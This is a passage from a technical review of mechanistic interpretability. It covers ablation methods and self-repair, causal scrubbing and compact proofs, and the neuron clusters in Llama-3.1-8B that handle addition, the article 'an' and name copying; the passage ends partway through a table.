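If a head adds 0.5 to the logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Some self-repair occurs because the model divides the residual vector by its size before the output. Removing a component usually makes the vector smaller, so the division scales up the remaining contributions slightly. Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the removed head supplied 0.5, and the divisor falls enough to scale the rest up by 2%. The new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, so it drops by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

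Another source of self-repair is "erasure". If a later neuron subtracts 70% of whatever an earlier component adds to a logit, removing the component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 30% of the component's direct effect. The amount of self-repair varied widely between tokens, and sometimes the correct token's logit rose after the ablation. These experiments removed attention heads, but the rescaling should affect clusters of neurons in the same way.

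A real cluster with a good backup in later layers will have a necessity close to zero, so the test will reject it. Removing components one at a time is a poor way to find such backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested this in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, a well-studied task. After "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should predict "Mary". On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, single ablations scored 0.60 to 0.75 at identifying the backup heads, while a ranking based on joint ablations scored 0.94 to 0.97.

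Redundancy also means that a search can return different circuits for the same computation, and several may pass the test equally well. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models for a simple copying task, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits contained different connections, but the connections specific to one group of words generally worked for the other groups as well. The connections that most groups shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers also trained small models to follow two rules that relied on different components, and the tests detected that difference.

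### Subject–verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B

Arora and colleagues used faithfulness and completeness to find out how many neurons a circuit needs. Their prompts were sentence openings from four templates. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do", although the nearest noun is plural. Each prompt had a counterpart that required the other verb form. For each template, they ranked neurons by attribution on 300 pairs. They then kept the highest-ranked neurons, replaced the activations of the rest with averages, and measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 new pairs.

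An MLP can be divided into units in two ways, using either its activations or the entries of its output vector. The activations $a_j$ are the 14,336 numbers in each layer just before the down-projection, the matrix that multiplies each activation by its output weights $v_j$ and adds up the results to give an output vector of 4,096 numbers. Much of the earlier work comparing neurons with learned features used the entries of that vector. Circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output entries.

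This is probably because activations have the privileged basis described in the first section, while the entries of the output do not. Keeping one activation preserves a computation that uses one neuron. But that neuron's output direction usually has nonzero values in nearly all of the 4,096 entries, so a circuit of output entries would have to keep most of them.

This left a smaller gap between activations and the features of sparse autoencoders. Arora and colleagues closed it by ranking neurons with RelP instead of integrated gradients. Circuits of about 200 neurons had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and were about as small as circuits made of autoencoder features. They counted a neuron separately at each position in the sentence, so the number of distinct neurons may be lower. The autoencoder circuits could also include an error term, a single unit containing everything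 the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, which if anything should have helped those circuits. Activations also came close to autoencoder features in two Gemma-2 models.

This is strong evidence that the neuron basis is good enough for at least one grammatical task. But the templates are narrow, and a circuit of MLP neurons does not explain attention's role in the task.

Keeping whole neurons also preserves more of a model's behavior than keeping only selected connections. In the same group's experiment on connections, keeping about 100,000 of them preserved just over 80% of the model's preference for the correct verb, whereas keeping about 200 neurons with all their connections preserved nearly all of it. Bayat Makou and colleagues found a similar difference in their copying circuits, where keeping every outgoing connection of a selected component, rather than only the selected ones, raised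 accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A test on whole neurons can therefore support a list of a cluster's members, but it provides little evidence about how they are connected.

### What replaces the removed neurons

The average in a mean ablation keeps whatever the prompts have in common. Suppose one neuron promotes verbs in general and has an activation of 3 on every agreement prompt. Another has an activation of 1 after a plural subject and −1 after a singular one. After "The parents", the possible replacements are:

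| Replacement | Verb neuron | Number neuron |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Mean over the prompts | 3 | 0 |
| Value from "The parent" | 3 | −1 |

Zero ablation removes information about both grammatical number and whether a verb comes next, while mean ablation removes only the number. Resampling replaces the activation with one from another prompt, which here supplies the wrong number. A cluster without the verb neuron could pass under mean ablation or resampling but fail under zero ablation. Whether it should pass depends on whether predicting a verb is part of the computation under study.

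Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed how much the choice of ablation method can change a published result. Wang and colleagues had reported that their circuit for indirect object identification recovered 87% of the full model's preference for the correct name. They used mean ablation, removed whole components, and distinguished between positions in the sentence. Other reasonable combinations of these choices gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and removing connections gave higher scores than removing whole components. Scores also varied widely between prompts, with outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

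Miller and colleagues also examined a tiny transformer whose weights came from a program, so they knew its algorithm exactly. The transformer computes the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character. Resampling from another input of the same length leaves the positions unchanged, so the connection seems unnecessary, but zero ablation removes the positions, which makes the connection essential. An earlier study had given three search algorithms lower scores for missing such connections. It compared their results with a reference circuit based on zero ablation, although the algorithms used resampling or an approximation to it. When the reference circuit was based on resampling, and two of the algorithms were adapted to score connections as the third already did, all three found the circuit perfectly.

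How well a circuit scores can depend on the test. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) evaluated its circuits by resampling from altered prompts. When tested with mean ablation instead, two of its circuits for completing Python documentation, in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, had an accuracy of zero, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still reached 0.92. The circuits that withstood the change generally kept most of the network's connections. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which used zero ablation as a check, one set of attention heads did very well when kept alone, but removing it had much less effect than removing the proposed circuit. The paper suggests that the set may be redundant, or that zeroing the other heads removed interference.

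Zero ablation can also push activations far from anything the model normally produces. Rushing and Nanda found that it disturbed the final rescaling more than mean ablation or resampling did. Zero-ablating one head could raise the correct token's logit even when the head had been supporting that token.

Shilov and colleagues use zero ablation throughout. The distortion this causes is unlikely to explain why the "an" cluster passes the sufficiency test, because a badly disturbed model would not reproduce the original prediction. However, it could make the cluster seem more necessary than it is. As a control, they removed six random neurons, which changed most predictions very little. But a random neuron is often nearly inactive, so removing six neurons as active as those in the cluster would have been a better control.

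### Testing what a cluster computes

A cluster can pass all of these tests even if its label is wrong, because ablation shows whether neurons matter but not what they compute. One way to test a label is to strengthen or weaken the cluster and see whether the output changes in the way the label implies. Arora and colleagues tried this on a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires getting from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. They found 257 neurons with high attribution, picked 23 with informative descriptions, and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, multiplying the activations by some factor changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the label. When they suppressed the Texas group, for example, the model still named capitals, but of other states. They chose the neurons by hand and the factor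 separately for each group, so they had some freedom to find settings that worked.

An interchange intervention tests a more exact prediction than ablation does. It runs the network on two inputs and copies the cluster's activations from one run into the other. If a cluster represents only whether the subject is plural, copying its activations from "The parent" into a run on "The parents" should change the more likely verb from "are" to "is". Copying them from "The secretaries" should not change the verb, because that subject is also plural. If it does, the cluster must also carry other information that affects the choice of verb, which ablation would not have revealed.

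Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, extends this to a description of the whole computation. Wherever the description treats two inputs as equivalent, the test replaces activations from one with activations from the other. In the agreement example, the cluster would receive activations from a random sentence with a plural subject, and everything the description treats as irrelevant would receive activations from random sentences of any kind. If the description is right, the model should choose verbs about as well as before.

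In its full form, causal scrubbing treats each path through the network separately, so one neuron can receive different replacements along different paths. Miller and colleagues note that the number of paths grows exponentially with depth, which often makes the full form impractical. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 attention blocks and 32 MLPs, and a path can go through or around each. That gives $2^{64}$ paths, or about 18 billion billion, without treating positions in the text separately.

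Passing the test is also difficult. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studied models trained to have few connections, which should make their circuits unusually easy to isolate. In early experiments, even one condition of causal scrubbing was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation, so the paper used mean ablation and acknowledges that it is a weaker test.

### Compact proofs

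All of these tests use a sample of inputs, and a description that holds on the sample may fail elsewhere. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) instead turns a description into a guaranteed lower bound on accuracy. The method amounts to a worst-case ablation. It assigns the most harmful possible values to the parts of the network that the description does not explain, then calculates how often the network would still answer correctly.

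Researchers trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The models' average accuracy was 99.9%. The head attended more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copied the number it attended to most.

The obvious proof is to run the model on all 16.8 million possible sequences. A shorter proof checks only sequences with at most three different numbers, namely the largest, the last and one other. This is enough because the head's output is a weighted average over the sequence, so a mixture of smaller numbers can't make the output worse than the worst of them would alone. Even shorter proofs rely on more of the description.

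| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Check sequences of at most three numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the description | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a looser bound on the errors | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. The shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because the description is only approximately true, and they have to assume the worst case for every deviation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) values the method for measuring accuracy and simplicity together. A description must be precise enough to give a useful bound and simpler than the network to give a shorter proof.

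Errors that follow no pattern are the main obstacle to using compact proofs on larger models. If ten parts of a network each have an error of up to 0.1 in an unknown direction, the errors typically add up to around 0.3, but a proof has to allow for a total of 1.0. The gap widens with more parts, and the bound soon becomes too loose to be useful. Gross and colleagues already faced this problem in networks with one layer and no MLP neurons, so a bound of this kind for clusters in Llama-3.1-8B is a long way off.

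### Testing all the clusters together

Shilov and colleagues tested their clusters one at a time. Showing that a collection of clusters describes the network would require keeping the clusters that are supposed to be active on a prompt, ablating all the other neurons in every layer at once, and comparing the resulting prediction with the original. Clusters that each pass alone could still fail this joint test.

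Small errors can add up. Suppose the correct token has a lead of 4 in logits over the only alternative, and replacing one set of layers with its cluster lowers that lead by 0.3. The KL divergence is then about 0.001, which would pass any reasonable threshold. If twenty such replacements each lower the lead by 0.3, it falls from 4 to -2, making the wrong token more likely, and the divergence is about 2. Errors in random directions would partly cancel, and the divergence would typically be around 0.03.

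Backups can also hide a neuron missing from the clusters. Suppose a neuron in layer 5 and a neuron in layer 20 do the same job, either one is enough, and neither belongs to any cluster. The sufficiency test in layer 5 removes the first neuron, but the second still does the job, so the cluster in layer 5 passes. The cluster in layer 20 passes for the same reason. Only the joint test removes both neurons and reveals that the description is incomplete.

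The agreement experiment comes close to a joint test because Arora and colleagues replaced the activations of all other MLP neurons at once. But they chose the neurons for one narrow task and measured only the model's preference between two verb forms. In the broader test described in the previous section, Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the needed weight components in every matrix of their small language model, which made its predictions clearly worse.

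A joint test of clusters would also need a rule for choosing in advance which clusters to keep on each prompt. Keeping thousands of them every time would leave so many neurons in place that passing would mean little. Choosing them after seeing which ones reproduce the prediction would also make the test too easy.

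## The addition neurons of Llama-3.1-8B

Researchers understand much of the computation in at least one cluster of neurons in a language model in detail. The cluster consists of 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that add two numbers. The model uses them both for "6+8=" and for "What month is six months after August?"

### Modular addition in small networks

The idea that neurons might add numbers by adding angles comes from much smaller networks. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons to add modulo 113, that is, to give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. The network learned to represent each number $a$ by the cosine and sine of the angle $2\pi k a/113$, for five values of the frequency $k$. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and a sum of 113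 or more automatically wraps around the circle.

For 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency explained over 85% of the variation in activation. These neurons fell into separate groups by frequency, and each group wrote almost only to the sine and cosine of its own frequency. The group for $k = 14$, for example, had 44 neurons. When the researchers replaced each of the 433 activations with a simple formula in one frequency, the loss rose by only 3%.

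*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that neurons in networks trained on modular multiplication also group cleanly by frequency once one replaces each number with its discrete logarithm, which turns multiplication into addition. These networks had at first seemed to mix all frequencies. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites work in which different training settings led networks to learn different mechanisms, even for modular addition.

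### A number as a position on several circles

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports a similar representation in three language models, including Llama-3.1-8B. The models represent a number by its position along a line and on circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. On a circle with period $T$, the number $n$ sits at an angle of $360° \times n/T$. These periods suit decimal numbers, since a number's position on the period-10 circle gives its last digit and its position on the period-2 circle shows whether it is odd or even.

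For 6 + 8 = 14, the angles on the three smallest circles are:

| Period | 6 | 8 | Sum of the angles | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 5 | 72° | 216° | 288° | 288° |
| 10 | 216° | 288° | 504°, or 144° | 144° |

The network holds cosines and sines rather than angles, so it needs an identity such as

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta .$$

On the circle with period 10, this gives (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) = −0.81, which is the cosine of 144°. The sine works similarly. Both require multiplying a quantity that depends on one number by a quantity that depends on the other, which a gated neuron can do.

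To read off the answer, a network can score each candidate $c$ by adding up $\cos(360° \times (14-c)/T)$ over the periods. With equal weights and six periods, the scores are:

| Candidate | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6.00 |
| 13 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 3.06 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 3.12 |
| 114 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6.00 |

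The small periods separate 14 from 13 but not from 4, and the large periods do the reverse. Period 100 alone would give 13 a score of 0.998, so a little noise could raise its score above 14's. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) reports the same pattern in a language model, where components with large periods approximate the size of the answer and those with small periods determine the exact number.

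Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that turns the circles for $a$ and $b$ into the circles for $a+b$. They also found weaker evidence of circles for $a+b$ in Llama than in the other two models, and thought Llama's gated MLPs might be the reason.

### Where Llama combines the two numbers

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied this step in Llama using questions about months, weekdays and hours, as well as plain addition. Each question gives a starting point, such as August, and an offset, such as six months. The offsets went up to two full cycles, which is 24 for months. On plain addition of numbers from 1 to 100, the model was right 97% of the time. Its accuracy on the other tasks was:

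| Task | Offset within one cycle | Offset in the second cycle | Answer before the cycle ends | Answer after it restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 82% | 49% | 100% | 55% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 51% | 95% | 65% |
| Hours | 97% | 45% | 100% | 61% |

The last two columns split the same questions by whether the answer falls in the same year or the next. "Three months after June" stays within the year, while "three months after November" runs into the next one. If the model only rotated around a circle of twelve months, the step from December to January would be no harder than any other.

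To find where the model combines the starting point and the offset, the researchers used distributed alignment search. It is an interchange intervention that copies only a few directions of the residual stream from one prompt to another. If $R$ is a matrix whose columns are these directions, $h$ the vector in the original prompt and $h'$ the vector in the other, the intervention gives

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + R\,(R^\top h' - R^\top h).$$

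The search trains $R$ until the copy has the intended effect. For example, copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer "December".

The researchers trained a separate $R$ for each task, layer and quantity, with at most 8 or 16 directions out of 4,096. At the last position of the prompt, the copies succeeded this often on new pairs of prompts around the MLP of layer 18:

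| Task | Starting point, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93% | 98% | 85% |
| Weekdays | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Hours | 94% | 96% | 94% |
| Addition | 62% | 64% | 97% |

Success in copying the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points after the MLP, as expected if the MLP had already merged the month with the offset. In plain addition, the two numbers were harder to separate even before the MLP.

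Llama represents months on a circle of twelve at the position of the month's name. At the last position, however, a circle for the answer does not reliably appear until layers 22 to 25, well after the model has combined the inputs. This suggests that the MLP in layer 18 works with something other than the circle of months.

### From "6+8=" to February

If that MLP adds ordinary numbers, its result for "6+8=" should also work in a question about months. Feucht and colleagues copied the directions that carry the answer from addition prompts into months questions. With "6+8=" as the source, the model answered "February", the second month, which matches 14 after subtracting 12. At layer 18, this copying produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time in all three cyclic tasks. For months, it did so about as often as the model answers correctly without intervention.

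Copying in the other direction, from "six months after August" into an addition prompt, produced 14 rather than 2. Over 60% of such copies gave the predicted sum or that sum plus 100. The model also distinguished 9 from 21, although both lead to September. When it answered a months question wrongly, copying still produced the correct sum (30 for "twenty months after October", for example) in 63% of cases. Many of its errors therefore come from converting the sum into a month, a later step that the study does not explain.

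These copies are stronger evidence than the search, because nobody trained the directions to work across tasks. A flexible search might find directions that happen to produce the right answers within one task, but that would not explain why a sum copied from plain addition produces the right month.

The extra 100 also fits the representation, because all six periods in the earlier table divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. The researchers suggest that, because the sums in the calendar tasks are always small, the model does not represent the hundreds digit there.

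Weekdays fit less well. The copies worked best with Monday as 5, but the experiment described next worked best with Monday as 2, counting from Saturday as 0. Feucht and colleagues chose these numberings after seeing the results, and they say they don't understand how the model numbers the days.

### Changing the sum on the circles

To test whether the model uses the circles, the researchers trained linear probes on addition prompts to read the cosine and sine of the sum for every period up to 150. Periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 stood out, while the signal for longer periods was strong but diffuse. The researchers also included periods 50 and 100, partly because they suit a decimal system. The same probes revealed circles in the months, weekdays and hours tasks, which were not in their training data.

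The researchers then moved the activation to the position of a different sum on each circle. For example, changing the sum for "four months after March" from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. On average, this shifted the model towards the intended answer in every task, but only with a steering strength of 10, which placed the activation ten times as far from the centre of each circle as before.

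Later layers can therefore read the circles, but a change of normal size may be too small to override the rest of the model. Results also varied between prompts, with steering working for most targets on "seven months after January" and largely failing on "three months after January".

### Choosing the 28 neurons

The researchers next looked for neurons in layer 18 that write to the directions carrying the answer. If $v_j$ is the output vector of neuron $j$, the score

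$$\omega_j = \frac{\|R^\top v_j\|}{\|v_j\|}$$

is 1 if the vector lies entirely within those directions and 0 if it is perpendicular to them. A random vector would typically score about 0.06 with 16 directions. The researchers set the threshold at 0.4 by eye, and 28 of the layer's 14,336 neurons, or 0.2%, passed it for addition. Shilov and colleagues later recovered many of the same neurons by gradient attribution.

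Each neuron's average activation rises and falls as the sum increases, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. These periods divide the 28 neurons into disjoint clusters. Each neuron writes to the circle with the same period as its activation, and the output vectors of different clusters are at right angles. A standard clustering algorithm that used only the directions of these vectors found the same clusters. This is good evidence for the division, although the algorithm was applied only to neurons that the researchers had already selected.

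### How a cluster adds

In questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons respond mainly to the starting hour through one set of input weights and mainly to the offset through the other. For one neuron with period 5, the gate responds to starting hours that are multiples of five, such as 15:00. The other factor responds to offsets that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by five, such as six hours. The neuron's activation is the product of the two, so it is large only for particular combinations of starting hour and offset.

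The remaining neurons read both inputs through both sets of weights. In plain addition, all 28 neurons do this, which may be related to the difficulty of separating the two numbers in that task.

One neuron is usually not enough for a circle. In an idealised case, a neuron multiplies the cosines of the two angles, which gives

$$\cos\alpha\cos\beta = \tfrac12\cos(\alpha+\beta) + \tfrac12\cos(\alpha-\beta).$$

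Half of this depends on the sum and half on the difference, which the model doesn't need. A neuron that multiplies the two sines has the same unwanted half, so subtracting its output removes the difference and leaves the sum. Llama's neurons follow this pattern only roughly, because the SiLU distorts one of the factors.

Feucht and colleagues show the neurons' combined effect for "four hours after 18:00". Each active neuron adds an arrow to its cluster's circle, with a length set by its activation. The arrows in each cluster add up to one that points towards 22, which is at 0° for period 2, 144° for period 5, 72° for period 10 and 36° for period 20.

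Two neurons handle period 2. One is active when an even and an odd number make an odd sum, and the other is active only when two even numbers make an even sum. They write in nearly the same direction, but the second neuron's activation is always negative, so they push the output in opposite directions. Setting just these two neurons to zero moved probability from the correct answer to its neighbours, as expected from the scores for 13 and 14.

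### Removing and isolating the neurons

The table gives the model's accuracy after changes to the layer 18 MLP, for offsets within one cycle. "Only the 28" means that all other neurons in that MLP were set to zero. "Flipped" means that the 28 activations had the opposite sign.

| Task | Intact | Only the 28 | Without the 28 | Flipped | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 20% | 14% |
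| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 15% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 16% | 4% |
| Addition | 95% | 86% | 24% | 3% | 0.5% |

The 28 neurons account for most of this MLP's contribution to the four tasks. With only these neurons, most errors in plain addition occurred when both numbers were large, which suggests that the threshold excluded some neurons with long periods. Without the 28, accuracy remained well above chance, so other parts of the model must also contribute. Feucht and colleagues do not report a run with the whole MLP set to zero, which would show how much of the task depends on this layer.

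The published table also has rows for offsets in the second cycle, but the label appears to be wrong. The intact model's months accuracy in these rows is 64.93%, which would be 93.5 of the 144 second-cycle questions but matches 187 of the 288 questions in both cycles. If the rows cover both cycles, subtracting the first-cycle results gives an accuracy on second-cycle months questions of 49% for the intact model and 64% with only the 28 neurons. The other neurons in the layer would then be lowering accuracy on the hardest months questions.

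The neurons also mattered on reworded questions, but they were not always sufficient. The intact model scored only 39% on a version that asked for the time of a flight a given number of hours away. Accuracy fell to 20% with only the 28 neurons and to 23% without them, so on this wording the model needed other neurons in the layer just as much.

### Shared between tasks but not between periods

Repeating the selection for each task gave these sets:

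| Task | Largest sum | Directions for the answer | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 21 | 8 | 15 |
| Months | 36 | 8 | 16 |
| Hours | 71 | 16 | 26 |
| Addition | 200 | 16 | 28 |

Every neuron in the smaller sets is also in the addition set, except one in the hours set. The addition neurons missing from the weekday and month sets have longer periods, which the researchers attribute to the smaller sums in those tasks. The number of directions may also play a part. The six circles need eleven dimensions, two for each circle except period 2, which needs one, so eight directions cannot hold them all. A neuron that writes to a missing circle would score low even if the model used it.

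Whether these clusters overlap depends on how one defines a computation. If each computation is the sum on one circle, each neuron belongs to exactly one cluster. The clusters also write in perpendicular directions, so they hardly interfere even though they work at the same time on the same prompt. If each computation is a task, the clusters overlap almost completely.

This second kind of overlap does not require superposition. The four tasks all use addition, whereas the pairwise construction computes many different ANDs, so a neuron can do the same work in each task. One neuron with period 10 responds in the same way to "seven hours after 06:00" and "seven months after June", helping to add 6 and 7 in both cases. The study tested only questions that call for addition, so these neurons could still have unrelated roles in ordinary text.

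## Neuron clusters found across ten million prompts

The researchers who found the addition neurons started from tasks they had chosen, whereas Shilov and colleagues, at Goodfire and Imperial College London, used ordinary text. They grouped neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that were repeatedly important on the same prompts, then investigated what each group does. They found thousands of clusters that passed their tests on new text. But on about 90% of the new prompts no cluster passed, and where one did, it accounted for only some of the model's layers.

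### The search and the tests

Half of the ten million prompts came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. A quarter came from English Wikipedia and a quarter from FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. The researchers also included about half a million prompts aimed at behaviours they expected to depend on few neurons, such as grammar in other languages, computer code and quiz answers.

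For each prompt, they kept the five neurons with the highest attribution in each of layers 0 to 29, 150 in all. They left out the last two layers, where importance was spread over more neurons even on a single prompt. They then linked the neurons by their co-attribution z-scores, ran the Leiden algorithm at six resolutions, pooled the resulting partitions, and kept clusters of up to 128 neurons.

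Seventeen neurons ranked in their layer's top five on more than 20% of prompts. The researchers removed these "always-on" neurons from the clusters but kept them running in the tests for sufficiency and layer necessity. Every sufficiency result therefore applies to a cluster together with the always-on neurons in the same layers.

They ran the tests on another ten million prompts from the same sources, of which about 8.9 million remained after they removed duplicates. A cluster passed on a prompt if the KL divergence was at least 0.7 in the tests for necessity and layer necessity and at most 0.2 in the test for sufficiency. If the intact model is certain of one token, a divergence of 0.7 means the token's probability falls to 50%, and 0.2 means it falls to 82%, so a passing cluster can still leave a noticeable error.

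### A check against the addition neurons

Before the search, the researchers checked whether their attribution score would pick out neurons that others had found with a different method. For each of the four arithmetic tasks, they ranked the neurons of layer 18 by average attribution over 256 prompts and compared the top 40 with the addition neurons already identified for that task.

| Task | Known neurons | In the top 40 | Share recovered |
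|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 28 | 17 | 61% |
| Hours | 26 | 20 | 77% |
| Months | 16 | 13 | 81% |
| Weekdays | 15 | 14 | 93% |

A random set of 40 neurons from the layer would include at least one of the 28 less than a tenth of the time, so the score clearly finds relevant neurons. But for plain addition, 23 of the top 40 are not among the 28. Some of these may be unrelated to the sum, while others may contribute to it without writing to the directions that the earlier study used to choose its neurons.

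This check covers only attribution, and the later steps could have scattered the addition neurons over many clusters. The full search returned an addition cluster of eight neurons in layers 18 and 19, which passed on a range of addition prompts. Shilov and colleagues do not report how many of the eight are among the 28. In one of their examples, a text mentions 43 active cases, 40 of them at the border, and the model has to predict the number of remaining cases. It predicts "three" with a probability of 0.88, but without the eight neurons it gives "four" a higher probability than "three". The prompt requires subtraction, so "addition" may be too narrow a label.

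### Six neurons for a vowel after "an"

After the article "an", the cluster that the researchers examined most closely promotes words that begin with a vowel. Given "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model predicts "essential" with a probability of 0.75. Without the cluster, its first choice is "crucial" (0.33), which fits the meaning just as well but would need "a". The cluster seems to constrain the first letter, while other parts of the model supply the meaning.

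The full cluster passed on 20,339 of the new prompts, and 99.7% of them ended in "an" used as an article. But a cluster could pass only on "an" prompts and still fail on most of them. The researchers therefore drew 8,000 prompts ending in "an" at random, whether or not the cluster had passed on them. They tested its six neurons between layers 2 and 14, one in each of six layers:

| Change to the six layers | Median KL divergence | Average change in the top token's probability |
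|---|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| Remove everything except four always-on neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| Keep only the six and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

The top token initially had an average probability of 0.57, so a change of 0.42 is large. The six layers contain 86,016 MLP neurons, and on a typical prompt ten of them were enough to reproduce the prediction closely.

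Removing the cluster made almost no difference on a small group of prompts. Many were fixed expressions such as "to give you an", where the wording already makes "example" very likely. The model can therefore produce a word that starts with a vowel after "an" without this cluster when something else determines the next word.

It is harder to tell whether the six neurons do anything else. The figure of 99.7% does not show that they are dedicated to "an", because a cluster passes only if it is sufficient. If one of the six also helps to complete some other phrase, together with neurons outside the cluster, the cluster would fail the sufficiency test on those prompts, and they would not count among the 20,339. Testing for this would mean removing the six neurons one at a time on prompts that do not end in "an" and seeing where the prediction changes. Shilov and colleagues report the effect of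 removing them only on prompts that end in "an".

### Removing every combination of the six

Six neurons have 64 possible subsets, few enough to test them all. The researchers tested each subset on 100 prompts on which the cluster had passed. In each test, they kept the always-on neurons and the chosen subset, and removed all other MLP neurons from the six layers. In the table, L14:11888 means neuron 11888 of layer 14.

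| Members kept | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| L14:11888 and L5:3846 | 0.07 |
| L5:3846 and L12:14182 | about 0.2 |
| All except L14:11888 and L5:3846 | 0.65 |
| L14:11888 alone | 0.68 |
| All except L14:11888, L5:3846 and L12:14182 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

L14:11888 is the strongest member and repairs most of the damage on its own, yet the other five do just as well without it. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting", meaning that the neurons contribute unequally to the same outcome and can partly replace one another.

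Removing any single neuron has no visible effect, but the pairwise ablation score would show the redundancy as a negative value. With minus the KL divergence as the output, the interaction between L14:11888 and L5:3846 is about −0.06 + 0.07 + 0.07 − 0.65 = −0.57.

Despite the word "redundant", the neurons need not monitor or compensate for one another. A rough calculation suggests that simple addition could produce most of the pattern. Suppose that the intact model gives nearly all the probability to words beginning with a vowel, and that removing members only lowers the lead $L$, in logits, of these words as a group over all others. Then

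$$D_{\text{KL}} = \log\left(1 + e^{-L}\right).$$

With no members, the divergence is 4.56, which corresponds to a lead of −4.5 logits for vowel words. With L14:11888 alone, the divergence is 0.68 and the lead is about 0, so this neuron adds about 4.6 logits. By the same method, L5:3846 adds about 3.9, L12:14182 about 2.2, and the other three about 2.5 between them. With all six, the lead is 8.6. Removing L14:11888 lowers it to 4.0, which still gives vowel words 98% of the probability. Removing L5:3846 as well lowers the lead to 0.1 and the probability to 52%.

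These are averages over 100 prompts, so the values are only approximate. But the calculation also fits two results that were not inputs to it. It predicts that removing any single member has almost no effect, and that L14:11888 and L5:3846 alone give an almost complete recovery. On this account, the neurons do not interact on the logit scale, and they look redundant only because a probability cannot rise above 1.

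Neurons in different layers can add up in this way only if their outputs mean much the same thing wherever they enter the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap tested this by moving neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Shilov and colleagues suggest that some of their clusters may repeatedly reinforce one or two directions, while in others different neurons carry out successive steps. They have not yet established which applies to the "an" cluster.

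### A copying cluster that depends on one neuron

Another cluster, with seven neurons in layers 23 to 27, helps the model repeat a name from earlier in the text. One prompt describes malware disguised as a file called Delta.exe. At a later point where the name should recur, the intact model predicts "Delta" with near certainty. Without the seven neurons, it predicts the generic word "location" instead.

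In this cluster, removing neuron L23:6134 raises the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. If the model had been certain of one token, a divergence of 7.37 would mean that the token's probability had fallen to about 0.06%. The other six members can't make up for the loss. They may depend on L23:6134 for their input, since it is in the cluster's earliest layer, or it may contribute far more than they do.

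The neurons cannot retrieve the name by themselves, because only attention can bring it from earlier in the text. Shilov and colleagues think the cluster may work with induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next, but they have not tested this. Seven neurons seem too few to represent every name a text might repeat, so they may help determine whether the model copies rather than which word it copies.

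"Cluster" therefore covers at least two kinds of group here. The "an" cluster still works on the tested prompts when any one neuron is removed, while removing a single neuron can make the copying cluster fail.

### What the clusters do

The next table gives more of the researchers' examples, with probabilities in brackets:

| Behaviour | Neurons | Layers | End of the prompt | Intact model | Without the cluster |
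|---|---|---|---|---|---|
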